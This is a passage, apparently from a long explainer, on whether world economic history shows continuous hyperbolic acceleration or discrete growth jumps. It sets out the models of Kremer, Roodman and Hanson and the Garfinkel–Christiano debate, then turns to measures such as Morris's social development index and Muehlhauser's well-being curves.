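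Kremer also considers whether technology could have accelerated by itself, with population growing in response but having no effect on it. To match the historical record, the growth rate of technology would then have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen about eightfold, but it clearly did not. He concedes that a more complicated relationship that changed recently could still explain the data.

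### The test on world population

Kremer tested the model on 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. Population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates in his basic regression, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the weighting and whether he included the years after 1960. Growth also rose with population in three other sets of population estimates.

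These results count against a single constant growth rate for all of history, but Hanson rejects that too. In his account, growth rates rise in steps and are also higher when population is larger, so a strong correlation between the two doesn't favour either account. Kremer's checks for sudden breaks are more relevant, but their results are mixed. When he gives longer intervals more weight, which he considers the better method, he finds no break at 200 BC, but there are signs of one without the weighting. He also finds a break at 1800 if he leaves out the years after 1960.

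He also points out that population grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073 percent between AD 1 and 1600, so the growth rate seems to have doubled within the farming era. But his table shows growth of about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, and only about 0.04 percent during the first millennium AD. Whether population growth sped up or slowed down in the farming era depends on where one divides the period.

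Poor data could have produced the pattern of continuous acceleration, and Garfinkel thinks the early figures are too weak to test it. Kremer replies that the bias in the data probably hides the pattern instead. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of the figures, thought that population rose after major inventions and then levelled off. If they filled gaps by guesswork, their guesses would have made history look more like a series of steps.

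### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

If the world were split into two isolated halves, exponential growth would continue as before, because each half would keep growing at the same rate, but hyperbolic growth would slow down, because each half would have only its own inventors. A rough natural experiment of this kind began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice at the end of the last Ice Age raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. These regions had almost no contact again until about 1500.

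Kremer assumes that these regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre. The largest should then have had the most inventors and made the fastest progress. The order in 1500 was the expected one:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
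| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island nearby, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if size had no effect on technology, the chance of the four surviving regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

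Four or five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also gets the numbers wrong. When fitted to the Old World's population density, it implies 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate. It also requires population to raise growth about six times as strongly as it does in the regression on world data. Kremer attributes some of the mismatch to uncertain starting populations, differences in land and limited contact across the Sahara, but he accepts that the simple model may be at fault.

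Even so, the comparison is better evidence that size causes progress than the worldwide correlation is, because several regions had the same length of time to develop. It is weaker evidence for continuous acceleration, because one version of Hanson's theory of separate growth modes also predicts that the largest region would be the first to find farming and industry. In that version, the chance of discovering a new growth mode is proportional to the size of the economy.

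### Roodman's model of accidents and acceleration

Kremer treats growth in each period as the formula's value plus a random error. In a real hyperbolic process, accidents would have lasting effects. A plague that kills a third of a continent also leaves fewer inventors for the next generation, while an early invention speeds up everything after it. The gaps between observations make this harder to handle. In Roodman's series for world product, the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. He therefore put the randomness inside the growth process:

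d*Y* = (*sY*^(1 + *B*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* · *Y*^(1 + *B*)) d*W*

The first term is hyperbolic growth. The second, *δY*, allows for steady gains or for steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge. In the last term, d*W* is a random push to output at every instant, and *σ* sets its typical strength. He borrowed this kind of mathematics from finance, where analysts use it to model share prices. He chose the exact form of the random term because it makes the equations solvable, but warns that it may overstate or understate how random history has been.

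The model produces a range of possible histories from one starting point. In 20 simulations starting in 10,000 BC, economic take-off came before 3000 BC in one, and in others it had not happened by AD 5000.

Roodman also revised the data. He dropped DeLong's allowance for new goods, reasoning that products had improved before 1800 as well, and went back to Deevey's figures for early foragers. Hanson had used Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people, but Roodman found that Weiss's own inputs give about 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained an error. Hanson's other figure, from Hawks and colleagues, is for the breeding population from which modern people descend, and more people may have been alive. Deevey's numbers are no more certain, but the nearly constant doubling time that Hanson found among foragers depends on using the Weiss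 and Hawks figures instead.

Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. Starting from world product in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data give medians between 2041 and 2060. Raising or lowering all the early figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, moved the median only to 2043 or 2050.

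Under the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, but that figure assumes the equation is correct. The results also depend on when the data series begins. When Roodman started it a million years ago, the fitted model implied a 98 percent chance that humanity would never take off. He prefers to start in 10,000 BC because language, which he dates to 40,000 or 50,000 years ago, probably changed how ideas spread.

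### Where history departed from the model

For most of the past 12,000 years, actual world product stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulations. He had fitted the model to the same data, so he also ran a stricter test. For each of 14 dates from 1600 onwards, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next observation.

World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the distribution that Roodman's model predicted from earlier history. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though those predictions took the earlier surge into account. The four most recent values, all since 1990, were unusually low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between high and low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent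 growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies.

World product has recently grown much more slowly than it would on a smooth hyperbolic path. With *B* at 0.55 and an end date of 2047, the growth rate in 2019 would be 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent a year. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year.

Hanson would expect roughly this pattern of errors, with a jump in the nineteenth century and a steady rate afterwards. Supporters of acceleration can reply that population size was never the only influence. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) built a model in which living standards hardly change for thousands of years and then rise steeply within two centuries. More people and more ideas reinforce each other in the model, but institutions that let inventors keep more of the value they create also play a leading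 role in his simulations. Including these institutions helps to explain the nineteenth century, but it adds an influence that population size does not determine.

### The fall in birth rates

As incomes rose, the world's average fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. More people still produced more ideas, and more ideas still raised output, but extra output no longer produced extra people, a step the mechanism had depended on.

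In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration eventually ends because technology outpaces human reproduction. Population can grow only so fast, even when food is plentiful, while technology improves faster and faster as the number of inventors rises. At some point births can't keep up, and income per person begins to climb. Kremer assumes that population growth increases with income among the poor and decreases with it among the rich, so growth slows once average income passes a certain level. Higher wages make the time spent raising children more costly, especially for women, and parents may choose to educate a few children well.

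Population growth slowed while incomes were rising. This fits Kremer's explanation of the 1960 formula's failure better than the view, found in the web article *End of the world in 2026?* and elsewhere, that limited resources were to blame. Scarcity should have slowed growth by making people poorer.

The same model can produce steady growth after the break. If ideas get harder to find and population grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at a constant rate too. Kremer shows that one pair of values for his two research parameters gives hyperbolic growth under Malthusian conditions, and technological growth of 2 percent a year when population grows by 1 percent a year. One theory can therefore cover both periods, but this result doesn't test the theory, because he chose the two values to match those two facts.

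Roodman is less sure that falling birth rates settle the matter. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person has grown fairly steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7 percent a year. American population growth may be the wrong measure, since Americans also use ideas from abroad. But his more general objection is that the standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and the labour force grow at steady rates. If societies can invest output in every input, including technology, growth tends to accelerate or collapse.

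He illustrates this with an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology that produces one unit of output. In the first generation, all four inputs double. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

Once population stops responding to output, further acceleration depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's equations, growth tends to accelerate when the combined strength of the feedbacks is above 1. With the input shares from his example and the low returns to research that he derives from American data for 1930 to 2015, the total is about 1.15 if extra output leads to extra people and about 0.86 if it doesn't. The shares are only illustrative, but they show how losing this link could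 turn accelerating growth into steady growth. Some supporters expect that machines able to do people's work will restore it.

### What an infinite forecast means

The 1960 formula reaches an infinite population only because it leaves out the limit on how fast people can have children. By 2002, it required population to grow by 4 percent a year, which is close to the most that any large population has sustained through births alone. The formula would have failed soon afterwards even if families had not become smaller.

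A pattern must therefore end by the date at which its formula reaches infinity, but it can end earlier. Population growth fell behind the formula about half a century before the predicted date, so a good fit to earlier centuries is not evidence that a pattern will last until the final decade.

Roodman thinks his projection of infinite output indicates the direction of growth. His equations assume that innovation spreads instantly in infinitely small steps, while real inventions take years to develop and adopt. These delays would keep output finite, but it could still become extremely large. When he added natural resources that the economy can exhaust, output rose steeply and then collapsed. He suspects that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, whether it is growing or shrinking. He leaves open whether the recent slowdown is permanent or a pause of about a century.

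## The case that the record fits no simple law

Hanson's steps and Kremer's accelerating curve both describe thousands of years of growth with a handful of constants. Garfinkel doubts that so few are enough. He posted *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2020, and Christiano and Roodman replied there at length.

Garfinkel compares two explanations of the Industrial Revolution. In the first, a single process ran from the start of farming to the twentieth century, and growth rates rose throughout because larger populations had more ideas. In the second, which he calls a phase transition, the process itself changed within a few centuries, perhaps because a barrier fell, the economy passed a tipping point, or a new feedback loop began. Both explanations allow for fast growth today, but only the first implies that the growth rate was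 already rising in the millennia before 1500.

He found almost no evidence of such a rise in the premodern record, and he concluded that a one-off transition fits at least as well. He didn't claim to have shown that premodern growth was steady, because most of the early figures are too poor for that. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

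### Testing the premodern figures

Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation *g* = *a* · *P*^*b* to estimates of world population, where *g* is the population's growth rate, *P* is its size, and *b* is 0 for exponential growth and 1 in Kremer's model. He started in 10,000 BC and added one date at a time. The estimate of *b* was significantly less than 1, and it did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750.

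With data up to 1700, the plausible range for *b* was about −0.2 to 0.5. Population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BC and 1700, so a *b* of −0.2 means that the growth rate fell by nearly two-thirds, and a *b* of 0.5 means that it rose twelvefold. If the figures are roughly right, they count against Kremer's strict proportionality but are compatible with either steady growth or a good deal of acceleration.

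The result also depends on how the intervals are weighted. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, *b* was significantly above 0 for most of the period. This was mostly due to the first interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, and the effect disappeared when he left it out. He had a reason to exclude it, since it roughly covers the beginning of agriculture, which could be a jump of its own. But someone who thinks growth accelerated continuously has no reason to treat those millennia as special.

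Roodman objected that Garfinkel was often testing the wrong value. Any *b* above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, so rejecting a *b* of 1 does not rule out hyperbolic growth at other values. Roodman's own estimate for world product, 0.55, is only just outside Garfinkel's range. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

Adding the centuries after 1700 makes *b* clearly positive, but a single jump in the growth rate would do that too. Garfinkel points out that the same regression would find a positive *b* in a world with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2 percent a year afterwards.

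### Steady rates, S-curves or a ceiling

Garfinkel considers Hanson's eras of constant growth rates the neatest alternative to hyperbolic growth, but he also describes two others. In one, each era follows an S-curve, in which growth starts fast and then slows until a breakthrough starts the next curve.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the economic historian Anton Howes explained why the gains from any single improvement fade. The first few hundred farmers to replace a plough with a tractor may gain enormously. Part-time farmers gain less, and once every farm has a tractor, the gains end. Tariff cuts stop helping once tariffs reach zero, and conquerors run out of land to conquer. Total growth therefore depends on how closely such gains follow one another. It can look exponential when they overlap, but the economy seems to stagnate when they are far apart.

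If farming as a whole followed an S-curve, growth was fastest when farmers were spreading onto good land, and it slowed as that land filled up. The average growth rate could be the same as in Hanson's account, but the slowdown within the era would be the opposite of the acceleration Kremer expects. Industrial growth might fade too. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the number of transformative inventions may be limited, and that people may have made most of them in the past 200 years.

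The other possibility is irregular growth under a ceiling, which Garfinkel thinks is the most likely of the non-hyperbolic patterns. Suppose a farming society can't sustain growth faster than half a percent a year. One region may grow at close to that rate for two centuries and then lose a third of its people to war or disease, while another hardly changes for a millennium. World growth depends on how many regions are doing well, so it follows no particular curve, but it can't stay above the ceiling. The Industrial Revolution then raised or removed the ceiling.

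Garfinkel expects the foraging era to have been especially irregular, because he thinks human evolution and changes in climate probably explain most of the variation in population. The ceiling theory is easy to reconcile with the data, partly because almost any series of slow growth rates would fit it. The theory therefore needs independent support for the claim that a ceiling existed.

### How each kind of economy grew

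Garfinkel's reason is that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to have grown by quite different means. For much of the foraging era, the main source of growth may have been changes in humans themselves. Foragers who moved from place to place also couldn't accumulate much equipment. Farmers could, and they also cleared land, acquired draught animals, spread better crops and breeds to new places, and gradually improved their methods through practice.

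Garfinkel recalls from a history of the Chinese economy that much of China's growth between about AD 200 and 1800 came from new crops. The first was an early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam. Later came plants from the Americas, which farmers grew where rice and wheat would not grow. Farmers also terraced hills and turned marshes into rice paddies. Larger markets and changes in property rights put existing resources to better use. New machines and methods seem to have mattered much less.

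Land and energy may have limited how far such an economy could grow. Doubling the workers and tools on a fixed area of farmland yields much less than twice the food, whereas a factory needs little land. Almost all the energy for making and moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but a waterwheel could only drive machinery right beside it. Coal and oil, and later the means to store and transmit power, removed this constraint.

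Kremer's model leaves out most of these differences and relies mainly on the number of possible inventors. Garfinkel takes this reasoning to an extreme, which he admits is unfair to Kremer. If each new idea is slightly harder to find than the last, a world of hunter-gatherers as populous as ours should soon innovate faster than we do, because they would not yet have found the easy ideas.

Roodman answered that economists use "technology" to mean anything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs, including its laws and customs. More people may also form more societies, which try out different arrangements and copy those that work. Garfinkel remained sceptical that institutions change mainly because people accumulate ideas. If he is right, institutions affect growth from outside the feedback between population and ideas, rather than being part of it as Roodman suggests.

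### The price of extra parameters

Christiano thinks Garfinkel gave the idea of separate revolutions too much credit before looking at the data. A model of separate revolutions needs six adjustable parameters: three constant growth rates, two dates for the jumps, and the size of random fluctuations. Roodman's equation has four, including the one for randomness. A model with more parameters can usually fit the data better even when it is wrong, so Christiano argues that a good fit should count for less.

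Suppose there are two theories of one country's growth history. The first has no adjustable numbers and gives the observed history a probability of 1 in 20. The second allows for a jump at any of ten dates and of any of ten sizes, so it has a hundred versions. One version gives the history a probability of 1 in 2, and the other 99 each give it a probability close to zero.

The best version of the second theory is ahead of the first theory by ten to one. But if all hundred versions seemed equally likely in advance, the second theory as a whole gives the history a probability of only 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200, which puts the first theory ahead by ten to one. The second theory loses its lead because its other 99 versions predicted histories that never happened.

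The penalty is smaller when other evidence narrows the choice. If old letters and tools leave only five of the hundred versions possible, including the good one, the second theory gives the history a probability of 1/5 × 1/2, or 1 in 10, and is favored two to one. Much of the argument between Christiano and Garfinkel is about whether historians supply such evidence.

Garfinkel says that most of the prominent economic historians he has read describe the Industrial Revolution as a phase transition, which made him sympathetic to that view at first. Christiano replied that such accounts are a kind of folklore about growth. He argued that Garfinkel shouldn't dismiss rough guesses about ancient populations while relying on an equally rough sense that history contains revolutions. Garfinkel called this a fair point. He answered that historians use much more than estimates of world output, but that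 their evidence is also far from great and they disagree about many things.

Christiano added that the best data, from after 1500, show growth accelerating over several centuries, and that three constant rates fit these data terribly. Hanson had the same difficulty and added an unexplained 58-year mode to his sum of exponentials. Garfinkel sees no reason why a transition should look like a sum of exponentials, especially in world totals that mix countries at different stages. He also thinks the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

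They also disagree about how much each period should count. If growth tends to speed up once every so many doublings, the periods with the most doublings are the most informative. World product doubled four or five times in the twentieth century, compared with about seven and a half times in the whole farming era. If speed-ups are equally likely in any year, the long farming era matters far more. Christiano prefers to count doublings, and he gives the five centuries after 1500 about as much weight as the 11,500 years before. But counting doublings also gives more weight to the slowdown since the middle of the twentieth century, which he accepts would be unusual under a theory of continuous acceleration.

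### Apparent jumps from random growth

A continuous process can seem to have jumps. Luck has lasting effects in hyperbolic growth, so a few good centuries can look like the start of a new era. Christiano generated histories from several models of random but continuous growth and found that two unrelated curves joined together often fitted them well. He thinks the surges that archaeologists find in different regions and millennia may also be chance variations in continuous growth. Garfinkel notes that the archaeologists usually connect these surges with the start of intensive farming.

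Britain is a harder case for Christiano, because if population size drives invention, the Industrial Revolution should have been more likely to start in a more populous country. Garfinkel points out that Britain produced a very large share of the period's important inventions with roughly a thirtieth of China's population. China is usually thought to have made little technical progress at the time, and most historians he has read see no sign that it was about to industrialise.

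Christiano is content to call the timing noise. In models like Roodman's, random delays of about 500 years are normal, so a process that has run for ten thousand years could easily have reached Britain a few centuries before China. He sees little practical difference between calling history random and calling it complicated, with many events that could have gone otherwise. Further study can explain a complicated event but may not help anyone predict the next one.

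He concedes that Roodman's model makes history too regular in one respect. It treats luck in one period as independent of luck in the next, but one slow doubling probably makes another more likely. The timing of any future speed-up would therefore be more uncertain than the model implies.

### Why many things changed together

Christiano accepts that there is a simple reason to expect a jump at the start of farming. Total food is what people find plus what they grow. The food they find fluctuates without much trend, while the food they grow increases, so the total starts to grow faster when farming overtakes foraging. This is the same mechanism as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. Christiano also suspects that other apparent jumps occurred when a small, fast-growing group became a large part of the world.

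He sees no equally simple reason for a jump at the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel had listed seven ways premodern farming economies differed from modern ones. Most production was agricultural, energy came from plants, and goods and news travelled no faster than wind or animals. Most people were poor, uneducated and largely unfree. Modern financial, legal and political institutions did not exist, many people despised commerce or did not believe in progress, and organised scientific research contributed almost nothing to growth.

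Christiano objects that a longer list of causes makes a jump harder to explain. If seven changes each raise the growth rate a little and arrive at unrelated times, growth speeds up in small steps, which over a long period look like continuous acceleration. To explain a jump, Garfinkel would have to say why the changes happened at about the same time.

Garfinkel gave two answers. People can observe that several things changed within the same few centuries without knowing why, and historians generally believe that they did. The changes may also have caused one another. He illustrates this with the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain, as he remembers it:

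1. Trade expanded in early modern times and caused a boom in England, especially in textiles.
2. Wages rose until they were unusually high, which made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour.
3. England also had cheap coal, which people were already burning in place of wood, so machines that ran on it were cheap to use.
4. Work in trade and manufacturing encouraged more people to learn to read and calculate, which helped them to develop the new machines.
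5. Invention then kept growth going after the gains from trade alone would have run out, and the new methods spread to other countries.

This chain meets the objection in principle, because changes that trigger one another can arrive together like a single cause. But Garfinkel admits that he never finds such chains entirely satisfying. Christiano replied that in this account growth had already sped up before the supposed tipping point, and that he would mostly want to explain and forecast this earlier speed-up. Garfinkel agrees that coal hardly mattered until the nineteenth century, so it can't explain the faster world growth between 1500 and 1800.

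Garfinkel also draws evidence from modern countries. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, although the two had much in common when they separated. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth down for decades, and growth can surge once a country removes them. Before the Industrial Revolution, every country may have faced such barriers, as well as a lack of coal power and artificial fertiliser. But South Korea could borrow technology and capital from richer countries. The first country to industrialise could not, so the comparison is better evidence that barriers limit growth than that removing them caused the original jump.

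Economists have also built formal models with phase transitions. In some, an industrial sector overtakes agriculture once technology reaches a certain level, and growth speeds up. Garfinkel doesn't endorse any particular model, but these models show that the idea can be made precise.

He thinks the work of historians, the differences between kinds of economy and the contrasts between modern countries count for at least as much as simplicity. He also distrusts the simpler curve for a more general reason. Whenever something's growth has recently sped up a lot, a hyperbola is often the simplest formula that fits acceptably, but he suspects that the speed-up is more often a one-off change.

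### What counts as a good fit

Roodman thought that neither side had a proper way to measure which model fits better. If someone writes *y* = *f*(*t*) + *e*, where *f* is a curve and the error *e* is whatever the curve doesn't explain, then every curve fits the data exactly. Roodman remarked that *f* could even be the outline of the Manhattan skyline, since *e* would make up the difference.

Comparing models requires an assumption about the errors, usually that they average zero and are independent, so that the error in one year doesn't help predict the error in the next. An S-curve that levels off in 1950, for example, would fall short of the actual population in every year after that. The errors might be small at first, but they would all be on the same side, which is very unlikely if they are independent. This pattern shows that the curve has the wrong shape. Once the assumptions about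 *e* are explicit, one can calculate and compare the probability of the data under each model.

Roodman credits Kremer as the only earlier researcher to check his errors in this way. Roodman therefore thinks Garfinkel went too far in his draft by writing that Kremer's main regressions show only that population growth has increased. Hanson, by contrast, reports how closely his curves fit the data but gives no theory of how the remaining errors arise.

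Garfinkel agreed that he had never said what evidence would satisfy him, and then proposed a standard. Given accurate population figures from 5000 BC to 1700 and a plausible model of the randomness, he would call the data consistent with hyperbolic growth only if the estimate of *b* were not significantly below 0.5. His own regressions assumed ordinary random error, in which shocks don't carry over, and he gives their results little weight. Roodman acknowledged that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than verbal argument.

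Growth in the nineteenth century was also improbably fast under Roodman's model, so he is open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes. But he objects that nobody has a simple theory of these episodes, one that derives growth from the current state of the economy, as his equation does, and produces jumps from it. As Roodman reads it, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that the beginnings of every later economy already existed among our ape-like ancestors 2 million years ago. With Hanson's 15-year doubling time, the formula values the industrial sector of 10,000 BC at less than 10^−200 dollars. The exponentials make more sense as an approximation that applies once a sector exists, but then something else has to explain how the sector began.

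### How far the disagreement reaches into the future

The two sides are closer on the future than on the past. Christiano thinks speed-ups happen more or less at random, on a timescale set by the current doubling time, so every doubling of output brings a significant chance of another speed-up. Recent decades of slow growth make him somewhat less confident. He considers further acceleration the most likely single outcome, but on whether history points to a great acceleration soon, he says only "maybe, maybe not". That is enough for him to reject the common assumption that the future will be like the recent past, and he looks to technology itself for better evidence. He said this conclusion would not change much even if Garfinkel were right on every point.

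Garfinkel thinks history gives less reason to expect explosive growth than a hyperbolic trend would. But if the growth rate has already jumped twice, he thinks the chance of at least one more jump is over 50 percent, depending on one's starting assumptions. He doesn't say by when, and he would put the chance higher if he believed in the hyperbolic trend.

They differ more about the next few decades. Christiano took Garfinkel's richer account of history to imply a much lower chance of rapid acceleration in that time. He objected that the account can't justify such confidence, since if revolutions happen for many reasons that nobody can foresee, another could come soon. Garfinkel agreed that his account leaves people more uncertain about the future, and thought that this uncertainty might be warranted.

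Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that either view of the past is enough to answer people who dismiss forecasts of explosive growth because such growth would break a long record of steady growth. He finds the answer somewhat stronger if growth has accelerated continuously. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that growth sped up in episodes that are all now over, which would support neither his view nor Hanson's.

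## Which measures of change to trust

Hanson, Kremer, Roodman and Garfinkel argue mostly about world population and world economic output. Both totals can grow for centuries while ordinary life stays much the same. People who ask whether change has been steady may be thinking instead of how well people lived, what they could do, or how often new things appeared. These did not all rise together, so whether history looks steady depends partly on the measure.

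### Totals and averages

By DeLong's figures, total output more than tripled between AD 1 and 1500, but output per person rose by only about a quarter because most of the gain went to feeding extra people. Total output therefore measures what humanity as a whole could do, while output per person is closer to how a family lived. Population needs the fewest assumptions because it doesn't require pricing anything, but it is a poor guide to output after about 1800.

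Living standards are harder to measure than either total. The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BCE. The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), thinks this is roughly true of food but not of other goods. Skeletons suggest that diets and health were typically no better around 1500 CE than in 4000 BCE. But Morris estimates from the remains of houses that people's supply of manufactured goods roughly tripled over that period, which means it doubled only about every 3,500 years.

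Living standards may also have fallen while growth sped up. Karnofsky guesses in Cold Takes that quality of life declined noticeably when farming began, because more people probably had to live under strict hierarchies or even in slavery. If he is right, the shift to farming, the largest proportional jump in Hanson's series, made life worse for many who lived through it.

### Morris's index of social development

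In *Social Development* (2010), Morris tried to measure how well societies could "get things done" from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. He wanted to compare East and West, so he followed the most developed part of each. His Western core starts in the hills of south-west Asia, moves through places including Egypt, Rome and north-western Europe, and ends in the United States.

The index has four components. Energy capture is the food, fuel and raw materials that people use, in kilocalories per person per day. Organisation is the size of the largest city. The other two are war-making capacity and information technology, which includes how many people could read, write and calculate. The region with the highest value for a component in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other score for that component is proportional. For energy capture, Americans scored 250 in 2000, when they used about 230,000 kilocalories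 per person per day, and people in the Western core scored about 41 in 1800, when they used about 38,000. Morris adds up the four scores with equal weight because he sees no good reason to prefer one.

His Western figures imply these average growth rates:

| Period | Energy per person, % a year | Whole index, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000–5000 BCE | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.023 | 0.023 |
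| 1000 BCE–AD 1 | 0.044 | 0.066 |
| AD 1–1700 | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1800–1900 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| 1900–2000 | 0.92 | 1.67 |

Growth speeds up until the Roman Empire, stops for seventeen centuries, and then returns at a much higher rate. This pattern fits neither a constant growth rate in the farming era nor a smooth acceleration. For the industrial era, the pattern depends on the measure. Energy per person grew at almost the same rate in both centuries, while growth in the whole index clearly accelerated.

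The extra acceleration comes mainly from weapons and information technology. Together they accounted for less than one point of the West's score in 1800 and 500 of its 906 points in 2000. But the size of their effect depends on the scoring. On Morris's scale, Western development rose about 18-fold between 1800 and 2000. If the 250 points for each component went to the highest value in 1800 rather than in 2000, the same data would show a rise of more than 350-fold, because the fastest-growing components would start with much more weight. Growth rates of the index therefore have no fixed meaning, unlike growth rates of energy or output.

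The early figures are also smoother than the past probably was. Morris estimated the best-known periods first and then filled in the gaps. His Western energy figure rises by exactly 500 kilocalories in each of the four millennia between 10,000 and 6000 BCE. For Chinese information technology, he assumed a constant score from 600 BCE to AD 1000, since he had no good reason to do otherwise. Figures like these can't show whether growth was steady between the best-known periods.

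Morris thinks his scores are probably within 10 percent of the truth, and he shows that errors of that size would not overturn his comparison of East and West. Such errors matter more for growth rates. His estimate of Western energy capture is only 3 percent higher for 1700 than for AD 1, so actual energy capture may have risen or fallen.

The index also leaves out population growth. Between AD 1 and 1500, the Western score fell by nearly a quarter while world population grew two and a half times. Anyone using the score to measure growth in the world economy would wrongly conclude that the economy shrank.

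Morris sees continuous acceleration. He describes growth since the Ice Age as exponential with a rising exponent, and calls the period since 1800 an extreme case of a trend thousands of years old. But he believes farming societies could not get much beyond 30,000 kilocalories per person per day. Agrarian empires pressed against that limit for nearly 2,000 years, until British entrepreneurs learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion. This part of his account is closer to Garfinkel's idea of a ceiling than to Kremer's model.

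### Six measures of well-being and power

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal project, Luke Muehlhauser, who was then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for measures that bear on human well-being and could be traced back to 1000 BCE. He chose to compare life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. He found no usable long series for happiness or the quality of people's relationships.

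All six curves are almost flat until about 1800 and then bend sharply upwards. In a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser summed up recorded history as "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialization, and it has risen by about 36 since. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed nearly a tenth of the world's people, by Muehlhauser's estimates, but neither left a lasting bend in the curves.

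Muehlhauser had no early data for several of his six curves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that little changed before 1800. Historians generally think life expectancy was between 25 and 30 years, so he drew a slowly rising line. He drew a similar one for the share of people who were not extremely poor. His source on democracy starts in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year. In *CarwilBJ's Twitter Archive*, CarwilBJ complained that Muehlhauser had projected conditions around 1800 back to the beginning of time and then got excited that nothing had happened.

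The other three curves are better supported, but they are not independent either. Energy and war-making capacity both come from Morris. Output per person comes from DeLong, who inferred most of the early values from population growth.

The vertical scale flattens the early centuries further. DeLong's figures for output per person rise and fall noticeably between AD 1 and 1800, but these movements are invisible on a chart that extends to $6,539, the figure for 2000. Muehlhauser's companion post notes that the sharp rise also appears on a logarithmic scale. That makes a real break more likely, though early figures that were estimated as nearly constant will look nearly flat on any scale. The blog post *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* adds that errors are probably larger for earlier periods, so slow early growth could have gone undetected.

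Two of the measures are also unsuitable for testing laws of growth. The shares of people who live in a democracy and who have escaped extreme poverty can't exceed 100 percent, so they have to level off regardless of what happens to the economy. Muehlhauser's comparison is good evidence that industry improved lives far more than anything else in recorded history, but it can't show whether growth was constant or slowly rising before industrialization.

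### Counting inventions, papers and patents

Muehlhauser considered counting new ideas, which may seem a more direct measure, but decided against it, mostly because the records are too short. Data on patents and research spending go back only a little way. One data set on the use of technologies covers much more time, but only at three dates (1000 BCE, AD 1 and 1500). Three dates give two growth rates, which might show a speed-up but not whether it was gradual or sudden.

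Even with longer counts, researchers would still have to decide what to count. Price's counts of journals, discoveries and engineers, which Hanson used, grew at different speeds, and any of them could be used as the growth rate of science. If the number of papers published each year doubles every 15 years while the average paper's contribution halves over the same period, knowledge grows by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls.

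Patent counts also depend on the law. A country that starts granting patents, or makes them cheaper, will have more of them without more inventions. Counts of papers and patents are useful for studying how much research people do and how they publish it, but they are poor measures of how much that research changes the rest of life.

### Lists of milestones

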